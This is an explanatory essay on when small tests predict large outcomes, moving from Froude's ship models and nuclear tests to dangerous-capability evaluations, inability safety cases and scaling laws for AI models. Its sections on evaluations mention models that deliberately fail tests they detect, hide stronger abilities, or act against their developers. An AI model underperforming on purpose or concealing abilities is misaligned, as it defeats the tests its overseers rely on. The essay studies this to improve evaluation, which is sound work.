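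The error rate matters because small errors add up. If each step goes wrong one time in a million and nothing corrects the mistakes, a product that takes a million steps has about a 37 percent chance of coming out perfect. At ten million steps, the chance is about 0.005 percent. The National Research Council used this kind of argument against simple self-assembly, in which molecules drift together and nothing corrects mistakes. A factory could inspect its parts and throw out the bad ones, but to say what the factory could make, its designer would still need to know how often each step fails.

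Some experiments gave partial support. The National Research Council described one team that used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can move single atoms, to take a simple organic reaction through all its steps. Another team placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. These results count against the idea that no tool can direct a reaction at a chosen site, but the experiments were slow and very difficult, and the silicon work needed an atomically flat surface.

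Drexler read the verdict as mostly favourable. In a summary reposted in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010), he said the committee had found that the analysis rested on accepted science and addressed the major technical questions, that only experiments could settle the critical ones, and that the research deserved support. He acknowledged the sceptical tone and attributed it partly to the unusual method. The Foresight Institute also put the call for experiments in its headline, *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

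His summary describes the science fairly but slightly overstates the committee's support. The committee endorsed research funding on the condition that it be based on investigators' ability to produce experimental demonstrations. Saying that Drexler was discussing what is possible and the committee what people will achieve is not enough to reconcile the two sides, because even a lower bound on what a factory could do includes an error rate, and the committee did not accept that anyone could calculate that rate reliably.

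The disagreement is about what a wide margin protects against. It protects against a number that is somewhat wrong, but much less against a reaction that the designer left out of the calculation. Phoenix argued that scientists should look for specific errors in the work and, if they found none, say "I don't know". That is reasonable advice, but a reader checking the sums is most likely to miss an omission. An experiment on a single tool can reveal the omission without anyone having to build a factory. If the tool performed the same reaction a million times without a mistake, the bound from the O-ring trials would put its error rate, with 95 percent confidence, below about three in a million.

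Even if all of Drexler's physics is correct, it does not show when the technology will arrive. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson thought there was probably little wrong in *Nanosystems*. He guessed that engineers had come 10 to 30 percent of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, which suggested one to three centuries still to go. As of 2026, nobody has built the kind of factory Drexler described.

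### Froude's ship models

Victorian shipbuilders could build a ship, but they couldn't tell beforehand how much engine power it would need, and mathematicians couldn't solve the equations for water flowing round a hull. William Froude, an English engineer, found a way to work out the power from measurements on small model hulls.

In the 1860s Froude made models of two hull shapes. *Raven* had the sharp, hollow bow that the leading theory recommended, and *Swan* had rounded ends that he drew "by eye from water birds". According to the Science Museum Group's *One of four original Swan and Raven models*, he built both in lengths of three, six and twelve feet and towed them behind a steam launch on the River Dart. Ferreiro and Pollara (2017), in *Clippers, yachts, and the false promise of the wave line*, report that the *Swans* met less resistance at higher speeds. The comparison between sizes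 was more important, because it let Froude test predictions from the smaller models on the larger ones. He became convinced that resistance grew with size in a regular way.

His rule follows from a short argument about waves. A moving hull pushes water up, and gravity pulls it down again. For hulls of the same shape, the wave pattern depends on the speed *V*, the length *L* and gravity *g*. The only combination of the three without units is *V*/√(*gL*), now called the Froude number, so a model and a ship with the same Froude number make the same pattern of waves at different sizes. When the Froude numbers match, the wave resistance is proportional to the density of the water times *V*²*L*². Since *V*² has to grow in proportion to *L*, this resistance grows as *L*³.

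Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods*, published in 1907, works through an example. A 20-foot model represents a 500-foot ship, so the ship is 25 times as long. Its speed must be √25, or 5, times the model's, so a run at 4 knots in the tank represents 20 knots at sea. At 4 knots the model's resistance, after subtracting friction, is 7.73 pounds. Multiplying by 25³, or 15,625, gives about 120,800 pounds for the ship in fresh water, and correcting for salt water raises this to 123,900.

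Friction between the water and the hull depends instead on a different ratio, *VL*/ν, where ν is the water's viscosity divided by its density. To match that ratio, the model would have to go 25 times faster than the ship, at 500 knots. No one can match both ratios in water at this scale, because that would require a liquid whose ν is 1/125 that of water.

Froude got round this by treating friction and waves separately. He towed flat planks to measure the friction on a given area and used those figures to calculate the model's friction. He then subtracted that from the model's total resistance, scaled up the rest, and added a calculated friction for the full-size ship. The separation changes the answer. According to Scientific American, friction on a ship grows with the 1.83 power of speed, which makes the ship's friction at most about 12,000 times the model's, well short of 15,625. The ratio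 is lower still because long surfaces have less friction per square foot than short ones.

The method's users knew its weaknesses. The friction figures came from small, smooth planks at low speeds, whereas real hulls are long and rough. They counted the drag from swirls of water behind the sternpost as part of the wave drag, because it was small in a well-designed ship. An error of a tenth of a pound in the tank became an error of about 1,560 pounds for the full-size ship, so the model had to be exact. Most tanks used models made of paraffin wax, but wax lost its shape in Washington's summer heat, so the American tank used wood.

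### Russell's objection and the trial of the *Greyhound*

Many of Froude's colleagues did not believe him. In 1869 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science recommended experiments on full-sized ships, and Froude was the only member to dissent. Leggett (2009), in *Shaping the Victorian Navy*, notes that the others were right on one point, since there was then no evidence that any law connected the resistance of models with that of ships.

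John Scott Russell, the country's best-known ship designer, rejected model experiments as invalid in an earlier dispute with Froude about how ships roll. When the Institution of Naval Architects discussed the plan for a tank, he said that small experiments were a pleasure to make but remote from anything practical on a large scale. He had tested more than 100 hulls himself, from three-foot models to 200-foot ships, and earlier experimenters had repeatedly failed to scale up their results.

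Russell's own career shows why they failed. He had concluded from his tests that a hull whose bow followed a particular curve would make no waves. Ferreiro and Pollara explain that this "wave-line" theory had no basis in physics and gave no way to estimate a ship's resistance from waves. For decades, full-sized ships seemed to confirm it. The yacht *America*, which followed the theory closely, beat 14 British boats in 1851, and clippers with similar bows set records. But James Napier lost money on every steamer he built to Russell's rules, and Nathanael Herreshoff later designed five successful defenders of the America's Cup without using hollow bows. *America*'s victory could not show that she was fast for the reason Russell gave.

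The Admiralty decided in Froude's favour in 1870, partly because his plan was cheap. He had asked for £2,000 and argued that making a single armoured ship ten feet shorter would recover that sum. He used the money to build an indoor tank at Torquay.

Froude still had to answer the objection about scale, so he tested a real ship, the sloop HMS *Greyhound*. A larger ship towed her at a range of speeds while instruments recorded the pull on the rope. Towing was essential because measurements of a ship under her own power would have combined the hull's resistance with losses in the engine and propeller. Froude then compared the results with predictions from a model. Scientific American says that the two agreed very closely. The ship's resistance was somewhat higher than the figure for a smooth hull, and Froude put the difference down to her rough copper sheathing. That explanation is hard to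 dismiss as an excuse, because roughness affects friction, which he had never claimed to get from the model, and because tests in tanks around the world later confirmed the method on other ships.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Brief Description Functions and Operation Experimental Model Basin* (1907) attributed the whole usefulness of model tanks to the truth of Froude's law. Froude had stressed from the start that models also had another advantage over ships. Nobody could be sure of having found even roughly the best shape for a ship without trying a very wide variety, and a navy can't build that many different ships.

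Full-scale trials could also mislead. HMS *Captain*, an experimental warship with heavy guns in revolving turrets, impressed the officers who oversaw her trials. In September 1870 she capsized in a gale off Spain, killing about 500 men. Her trials had not included a storm like that one. Leggett records that naval architects had cautioned against the design, and the court martial blamed her large sail area combined with her low sides.

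### Nuclear weapons, tested and untested

In 1945 American scientists had two types of atomic bomb. They were so confident in the simpler one, which used uranium, that they let the military drop it on Hiroshima on August 6 without a full test. They had tested its parts and measured the nuclear behaviour of its material in the laboratory. Suitable uranium was also very scarce, and a full test would have used up enough for a bomb. They trusted their calculations for the plutonium bomb much less, so they exploded one in the New Mexico desert on July 16, before the military dropped another on Nagasaki on August 9. Their bets on the power of the test explosion ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the usual estimate of the result is about 21,000 tons.

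The same people, using the same physics, therefore accepted calculation for one device but required a full-scale test of the other. They judged each design by how much could go wrong that their smaller tests had not covered.

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had left out a nuclear reaction that supplied much of the energy. Their arithmetic was sound for the reactions they included, and the laws of physics were not in doubt. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 men of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

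The Bravo prediction of 6 million tons was correct as a lower bound but not as an upper bound, which people downwind needed. Omitting a process from the calculation can also make a lower bound too high. In April 1954 Castle Koon, another device in the same series, yielded about 110,000 tons when its designers had predicted around a million. Exploratory engineers look for lower bounds, and Koon would have fallen short even if its designers had allowed a margin of two or three, which would be generous for a bridge.

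The American nuclear stockpile seems to show that calculation can now entirely replace an actual attempt. The United States last carried out an explosive nuclear test in September 1992, and its weapons laboratories have certified the stockpile without one since. Their scientists take sample weapons apart, run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulate complete explosions on some of the world's largest computers. Each year the laboratory directors report whether they need a test to resolve any problem.

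These simulations draw on more than 1,000 earlier tests. The scientists know how the designs behaved when new, and have to work out whether decades of ageing, or a replaced part, would change that. This requires much less extrapolation than predicting how a new device would behave. In the 2000s the government planned a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and hoped to certify it without a test. Independent scientific reviewers wrote in 2007 that certification was "not yet assured", and Congress soon stopped funding it. The laboratories have good reasons for their confidence in the old weapons, but certifying a weapon does not confirm that it works, and nobody has compared their predictions with a nuclear explosion for more than thirty years.

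### What a scale model needs

Froude could use small hulls because he knew which forces make waves. He didn't have to solve the equations, but he had to know what went into them to work out which speed in the tank corresponded to 20 knots at sea. Russell had thousands of measurements but no law for scaling them up. More of the same measurements would not have helped, because he couldn't tell which features of a small hull's behaviour would carry over to a large one.

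The model must also match the real thing in the ratios that the laws depend on. A model with the right shape can still be running at the wrong speed. When matching one ratio prevents matching another, engineers have to separate the effects, as Froude did with friction, or change something else. Air flows differently round a small wing, so in the early 1920s American aircraft researchers built a wind tunnel that compressed the air to about 20 atmospheres. The denser air made up for the smaller size, so a model one-twentieth as large could match a real aircraft's ratio at the same speed.

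A matched ratio protects only against effects that the designer knows about. In 1894 Charles Parsons launched *Turbinia*, the first ship driven by a steam turbine, and she barely reached 20 knots, far below her intended speed. Her propeller turned so fast that the pressure behind its blades fell until the water boiled, leaving the blades spinning partly in vapour. An ordinary towing-tank test would not have revealed this. At 1/25 scale, the pressures caused by the water's motion are 25 times smaller than at sea, but air pressure is the same, so the water stays much further from boiling. Parsons built a small tank with water already close to boiling, saw bubbles form around a model propeller, and redesigned the ship. By 1897 she could do about 34 knots. This model was a good guide because Parsons had learned from the full-sized ship's failure what it needed to reproduce.

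Engineers can't be certain in advance that they have met these conditions, because each involves a judgement of similarity, as any projection from test to use does. A full-scale trial checks all these judgements at once, and it is especially valuable because it tests the method as well as the ship. After the *Greyhound* trial, a builder could rely on the tank for a new hull without first towing a full-sized version, so one full-scale trial made many others unnecessary. But a trial supports the method only for similar cases, and a trial of a sloop's hull could not confirm predictions about *Turbinia*'s propeller.

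Froude could check his predictions by towing the full-size *Greyhound*, but a wholly new technology has no full-size version to test. Its builders can still predict each size from the smaller ones before they make it, as Froude did on the Dart. AI scaling laws resemble this part of his work more than his formula, since researchers do not derive them from known laws. Nobody can yet make such predictions for molecular manufacturing, because nobody has a small working factory from which to predict a larger one.

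## The case for smaller tests of dangerous capabilities

Researchers can test an existing AI model directly, but a full test of whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon would require a novice to make one with its help. A company that wants to release the model also usually has to persuade others that the model can't give such help, and no finite number of failures strictly proves that. Supporters of smaller tests think they can still learn enough to act on by testing something safer that the dangerous task depends on. Their main tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm.

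*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made the early case for these tests. Its 21 authors came from universities, research centres and the companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They distinguished a model's ability to cause such harm from its tendency to do so, and listed nine dangerous abilities a model might have, including hacking, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself. As a simple rule, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own.

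Some of the first tests were simple. In one game that Google DeepMind was developing, the model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that its models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. The models came nowhere near succeeding at most tasks that involved acquiring resources or improving themselves. Mary Phuong and her colleagues described tests of this kind at length in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

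### From a threat model to a decision

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who could cause a harm, how they could do it, and which abilities each step needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that testers typically start from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure. They can study past cases, such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017. They also consider which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable the attackers are, from novices to state-backed groups.

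Next, testers look for the steps where would-be attackers now get stuck, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls bottlenecks. If experts believe that novices who want a biological weapon would fail at the laboratory work, testers should find out whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work. As long as the bottleneck remains, the model's help with other steps matters much less.

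Testers then choose a proxy task for each ability. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes one that OpenAI reported in November 2026. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on the results. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology and chemistry tests for another model, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments. Governments are building their own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that a US government centre developed with Scale AI. They are meant to help measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. The developers have kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the ability.

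A more realistic proxy is a trial in which novices attempt a harmless version of the whole sequence of steps, some with the model and some without. The difference in the groups' results measures uplift directly, and testers don't have to guess which step is the bottleneck.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance. Testers often use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might find a way round the refusals. They put the model in a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They may also allow many tries or train the model further on similar tasks. How far they should go depends on the threat model, since a novice will mostly rely on simple prompts and well-known tricks, while a state might retrain a stolen copy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage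 in which OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Testers compare a test's result with a threshold, which companies usually state in words. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of rare experts. In September 2026 the company judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

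A test produces a score, so someone has to decide which score shows that a model has the dangerous capability. Testers often use the performance of human experts as the dividing line, but that performance can be only loosely related to the capability. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that the next version of the model had not reached CB-2, but complained that it was unclear what higher score would have changed the verdict.

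The last step is deciding how to act on the results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Other companies decide less mechanically. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one set of Anthropic's evaluations, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to yes-or-no thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk.

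### What a failure can rule out

Ruling out a capability means concluding from test results that a model lacks it. The tests use a proxy for the dangerous task, and a pass is bad news because it means the model completed the proxy. If the dangerous task requires the ability that the proxy tests, a model without that ability can't do the dangerous task, just as someone who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel.

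The argument doesn't work in reverse, since most people who can swim a length could not swim the Channel. An easy proxy is therefore good for ruling a capability out but poor for showing that a model has it. As models improve, they pass the easy proxies, and testers have to use harder ones. Testers are less sure that every route to the harm requires success at a harder proxy, so failing it is weaker evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

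A model that fails a test may still be dangerous, because an attacker could find a route that avoids the tested ability or get that ability from somewhere else. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. Each fails the test alone, but an attacker could use them together.

### An inability argument for cyber attacks

Companies and governments have begun to set out this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as a claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. In its *Safety case template for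 ‘inability’ arguments*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says this argument is implicit whenever anyone uses capability tests to show that a system is safe.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyber attacks, as a template for developers to fill in. In its main example, the threat model is that an AI model helps someone without technical expertise attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a practice system. One set tests whether the model can find software flaws, and the other whether it can exploit them.

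If a model scores below the apprentice's level on both sets, it still takes at least five inferences to conclude that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

The first inference is that a model with a low score really cannot do the challenges. It holds only if the testers made no serious mistakes and drew out the model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues would support it with records of the test runs, independent review and signs that further effort had stopped helping. They acknowledge that a state might use a private collection of software flaws to train the model better than the testers did. They thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 would fail on purpose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, treats deliberate failure as a real problem for models that can detect a test.

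The second inference is that a model that fails in the tested arrangement would also fail in any arrangement an attacker would use. A model might work alone in a harness, work with occasional hints from a person, or only answer a person's questions. These arrangements can give different results, so experts have to justify the testers' choice of which to try.

The third is from the challenges to real infrastructure. The swimming argument works only if the dangerous task requires success at the proxy, but Goemans and colleagues define a proxy more loosely, as a task on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability. Failing such a proxy makes inability likely but doesn't prove it. To set the pass mark, testers can give the same challenges to non-experts and apprentices, although people in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. A company eager to release its model also has a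 reason to choose challenges the model does badly on.

The fourth inference is from the tested threat models to every known kind of attack. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" threat models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumes that attacks that are harder for people are generally harder for models too. But a model can be bad at something novices find easy and good at something that takes people years to learn. Some attack methods are also secret, so a company may need a government's help to know which ones to test.

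The last inference is from known attacks to all attacks. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on the company to watch for new attacks after release, revise the safety case, and withdraw the model if necessary. This part of the safety case depends on what Pinch called current tests, rather than on an argument from inability. Harm may occur before the company responds, and a company can't withdraw a model that it has let people download.

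Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities. If each of the five inferences had a 95 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 77 percent of the time. If any of them failed, the model might still be harmless, but the test would not have shown that it was.

The AI Security Institute considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold. When a model is far below the threshold, testers can be somewhat wrong about the pass mark or the elicitation and still reach the right conclusion. Drexler relied on wide margins for the same reason, and here too they can fail if the testers have overlooked a route to the harm.

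### The advantages over waiting

The builders of SDI could not stage even one realistic attack. But AI testers can give a model the same challenge thousands of times from the same starting point, and change one tool or instruction to see whether it matters. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish mostly automated comparisons with earlier models within days, and tests of bottlenecks in a few days to a couple of weeks. An independent group with access to the model can repeat a test.

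The most realistic tests take far more resources. The Forum calls full threat simulations extremely resource-intensive and suggests that developers might run them periodically instead of for every model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1, highlighted how much that verdict depended on tests that need a lot of human work.

Testing can also happen before anyone is hurt, so that developers don't first learn what a model can do from a serious attack. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test at regular intervals during training, and to test weaker models beforehand for precursor capabilities, which are easier abilities that may give warning of the dangerous ones. They also proposed that companies release models on a small scale first and widen access as evidence of safety accumulated.

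Perhaps the best argument for smaller tests is that they let a company risk a false alarm rather than a missed danger. It can treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, which requires much less evidence than proving that the model is dangerous. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, after more tests, it believed that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. The earlier, weaker finding had given the company and the public more than three weeks' warning.

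Google took a similar precaution with an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that the model had reached none of the company's critical levels, but that its ability to help with cyber attacks had risen significantly. Google therefore planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

Parnas argued that nobody could justifiably trust a missile shield, and a shield that nobody trusts is of little use to a government that wants to rely on it. His argument only partly applies to tests of dangerous capabilities, because a company that doesn't trust its evidence about a model can still act sensibly by adding safeguards or delaying the release. But these measures take time and money, and the company that pays for them usually also chooses the tests and judges the results.

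### Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart think developers should run these tests but should not offer the results as evidence of safety unless they can justify certain assumptions. Three of these concern models that already exist: the testers have considered every relevant threat model, success at each proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous task, and the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. If all three hold, a model that fails every proxy task lacks the dangerous capabilities, but if any one is false, a dangerous model could fail them all.

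They think developers may be able to justify the assumptions when the worry is that people will misuse a model. Testers then only have to think of the routes that malicious people would think of, and get as much out of the model as those people could. Testers can have an advantage, because they can retrain the model and remove its safety training, while the public may only be able to send it messages that the company monitors. The assumptions are harder to justify if the attacker is a well-resourced state.

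Smaller tests are even harder to justify when the worry is that a model will cause harm on its own, because testers can no longer use human attackers as a standard. A model might notice a route that no person would consider, or complete the dangerous task without needing the tested skill. Testers would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart saw no clear way to show that anyone had done so.

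They concluded that regulators should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and stop development if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they wanted the assumptions to hold "with very high probability". That would have been a severe standard for the models of 2023, which failed at so many tasks that an overlooked route to catastrophe seemed unlikely. It is easier to defend for recent models, which have a much smaller safety margin. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High thresholds for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement.

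Some developers now state such assumptions openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the company's argument about models that might act against its wishes into numbered claims, such as "Threat modeling is sufficient", so critics can dispute a particular claim instead of the whole verdict. The report also lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

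### How much a failed test should change someone's mind

The three assumptions are rarely certain, so a failed test should lower the probability that a model is dangerous by an amount that has to be calculated. We can do this with Bayes' rule, given a starting probability and two error rates. The figures here are invented.

Suppose that, before the test, there is a 20 percent chance that the model is capable of the dangerous task. A model that is incapable of it fails the test 95 percent of the time, and a capable one fails 10 percent of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model is capable is

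(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.026

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are capable and 800 are not. Twenty of the capable models and 760 of the others fail the test, so 20 of the 780 failures, or about 2.6 percent, come from capable models. If half of the capable models fail instead, they account for 100 of 860 failures, or about 12 percent.

A pass is strong evidence of capability. At the original rates, 180 capable models and 40 incapable ones pass, so a pass raises the probability that a model is capable from 20 percent to about 82 percent.

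The dispute over these tests is mainly about error rates. Supporters believe that good testers seldom miss a capable model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, without justified assumptions, nobody knows how often testers miss one. The error rate can determine whether a company should add safeguards. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones. The company should then add them whenever the probability of danger is above 5 percent. If a model fails the test, that probability could fall below 5 percent if capable models fail 10 percent of the time, but stay above it if they fail half the time.

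Testers can reduce some kinds of error by repeating the test. If a capable model succeeds at a challenge on one try in ten, a single try misses the capability 90 percent of the time, but 22 independent tries miss it just under 10 percent of the time. Repetition doesn't help when the same fault affects every try, such as a missing tool or a proxy that tests a skill the dangerous task doesn't need. Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions are mostly about faults of this kind.

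Repeating a test also becomes impractical when success is very rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a proof that if a harm is rare enough, no feasible number of clean results can certify its absence. By the formula used for the O-ring trials, showing that a model produces a harmful result less than once in 100,000 tries requires about 300,000 tries with no harmful result. The paper concludes that in such cases people should require other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

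A cautious company can lower the pass mark. Suppose that capable models then fail 2 percent of the time and incapable ones pass by mistake 30 percent of the time. A failure now lowers the probability of danger to about 0.7 percent, while a pass raises it only to about 45 percent. The company misses fewer dangerous models but has to investigate many more harmless ones.

To measure how often capable models fail a test, testers need models they know are capable, and for years they had hardly any. They can now give an older test to a model that has shown the ability in a more realistic trial. If that model often fails the older test, testers should be less confident that earlier models that failed it lacked the ability.

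## Whether tests of today's AI models predict the next ones

Researchers can't run even a small test on a model that hasn't been trained, so anyone who wants to know whether next year's model will complete a three-week project has to reason from existing models. Unlike Froude, AI researchers have no physical law for scaling up their results. They rely on formulas fitted to earlier models, and the most reliable of these predicts a quantity that matters little in itself to people outside the field.

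### The scaling law for training loss

A language model learns by predicting text. For each position in a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it was one eighth, the loss is about 2.08. Developers average the loss over many tokens, usually from text they kept out of the training data.

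The average loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power to train their models:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove, since nobody can predict every word of a text. If *b* were −0.1, ten times as much computing power would cut the first term by about 21 percent, and 10,000 times as much by about 60 percent.

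A more detailed version separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on, and the other letters are fitted constants. Developers use this version to decide how to split a fixed budget between a larger model and more data.

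The loss may fall so smoothly because it averages over many predictions that draw on different knowledge. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, and larger models can learn more of them. On that view, the average loss could fall smoothly even if each skill appeared abruptly, because different skills would appear at different model sizes. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show that any particular ability will improve smoothly.

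### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts about GPT-4 based on much smaller models. OpenAI made the first shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. It fitted a formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, then used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very close.

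The other forecast concerned an ability. HumanEval is a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test problems, in which a model writes short functions in the programming language Python. On a subset of the problems, OpenAI found an approximate relationship between the pass rate and computing power:

−average of log(pass rate) = α*C*^(−*k*)

Both α and *k* are positive constants. A left side of 1.2 corresponds to a typical pass rate of about 30 percent, and 0.6 to about 55 percent. Before training finished, OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered a prediction for each group. It based these predictions on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The company showed the result for one group, which matched the prediction very well. It wrote that the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did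 worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Predicting across a factor of a thousand is an achievement, but OpenAI could do it only for problems that every smaller model had solved at least once in many tries. The method could therefore be used to predict how fast an existing ability would improve, but not when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones had failed. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or computing power.

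OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One task, called Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, so extending their results would have predicted a still lower score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Altman's remark that same year that predicting a model's abilities was a guessing game is therefore consistent with his company's report, whose predictions covered the loss and some abilities that smaller models already had.

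### Why test scores are harder to predict than the loss

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for the point at which the predictability disappears. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. At each stage of the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score, they measured how closely the result for each question tracked the computing power used in training.

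The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For about 90 percent of a set of school science questions, this logarithm had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power. The next step compares the right answer's probability with those of the wrong answers offered, and after that only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that strong. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

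Suppose a small model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 2 percent and a wrong answer 1 percent, with the rest going to words that aren't among the choices. A larger model gives the two answers 6 and 7 percent, respectively. Its loss on the right answer is lower because that answer's probability has tripled, but it gets the question wrong because the wrong answer is now more probable. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes as models grow.

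### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it simply by extending the smaller models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples. Versions of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then their scores rose sharply.

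A failed test can mislead people about larger models. Word in Context is a benchmark in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers reasonably suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat guessing without a major change of that kind, so more scale turned out to be enough.

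A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for coming close. One requires the model to give the right option the highest probability, and the other requires the whole answer to match exactly.

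"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring rule can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. When GPT-3 models added four-digit numbers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly if only perfect answers counted, but the same answers showed steady improvement with model size when scored by how many tokens were wrong. On a test with many more problems, even the small models did better than chance, which a shorter test had been too coarse to show. The paper also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported this, by choosing a scoring rule that required several correct answers in a row.

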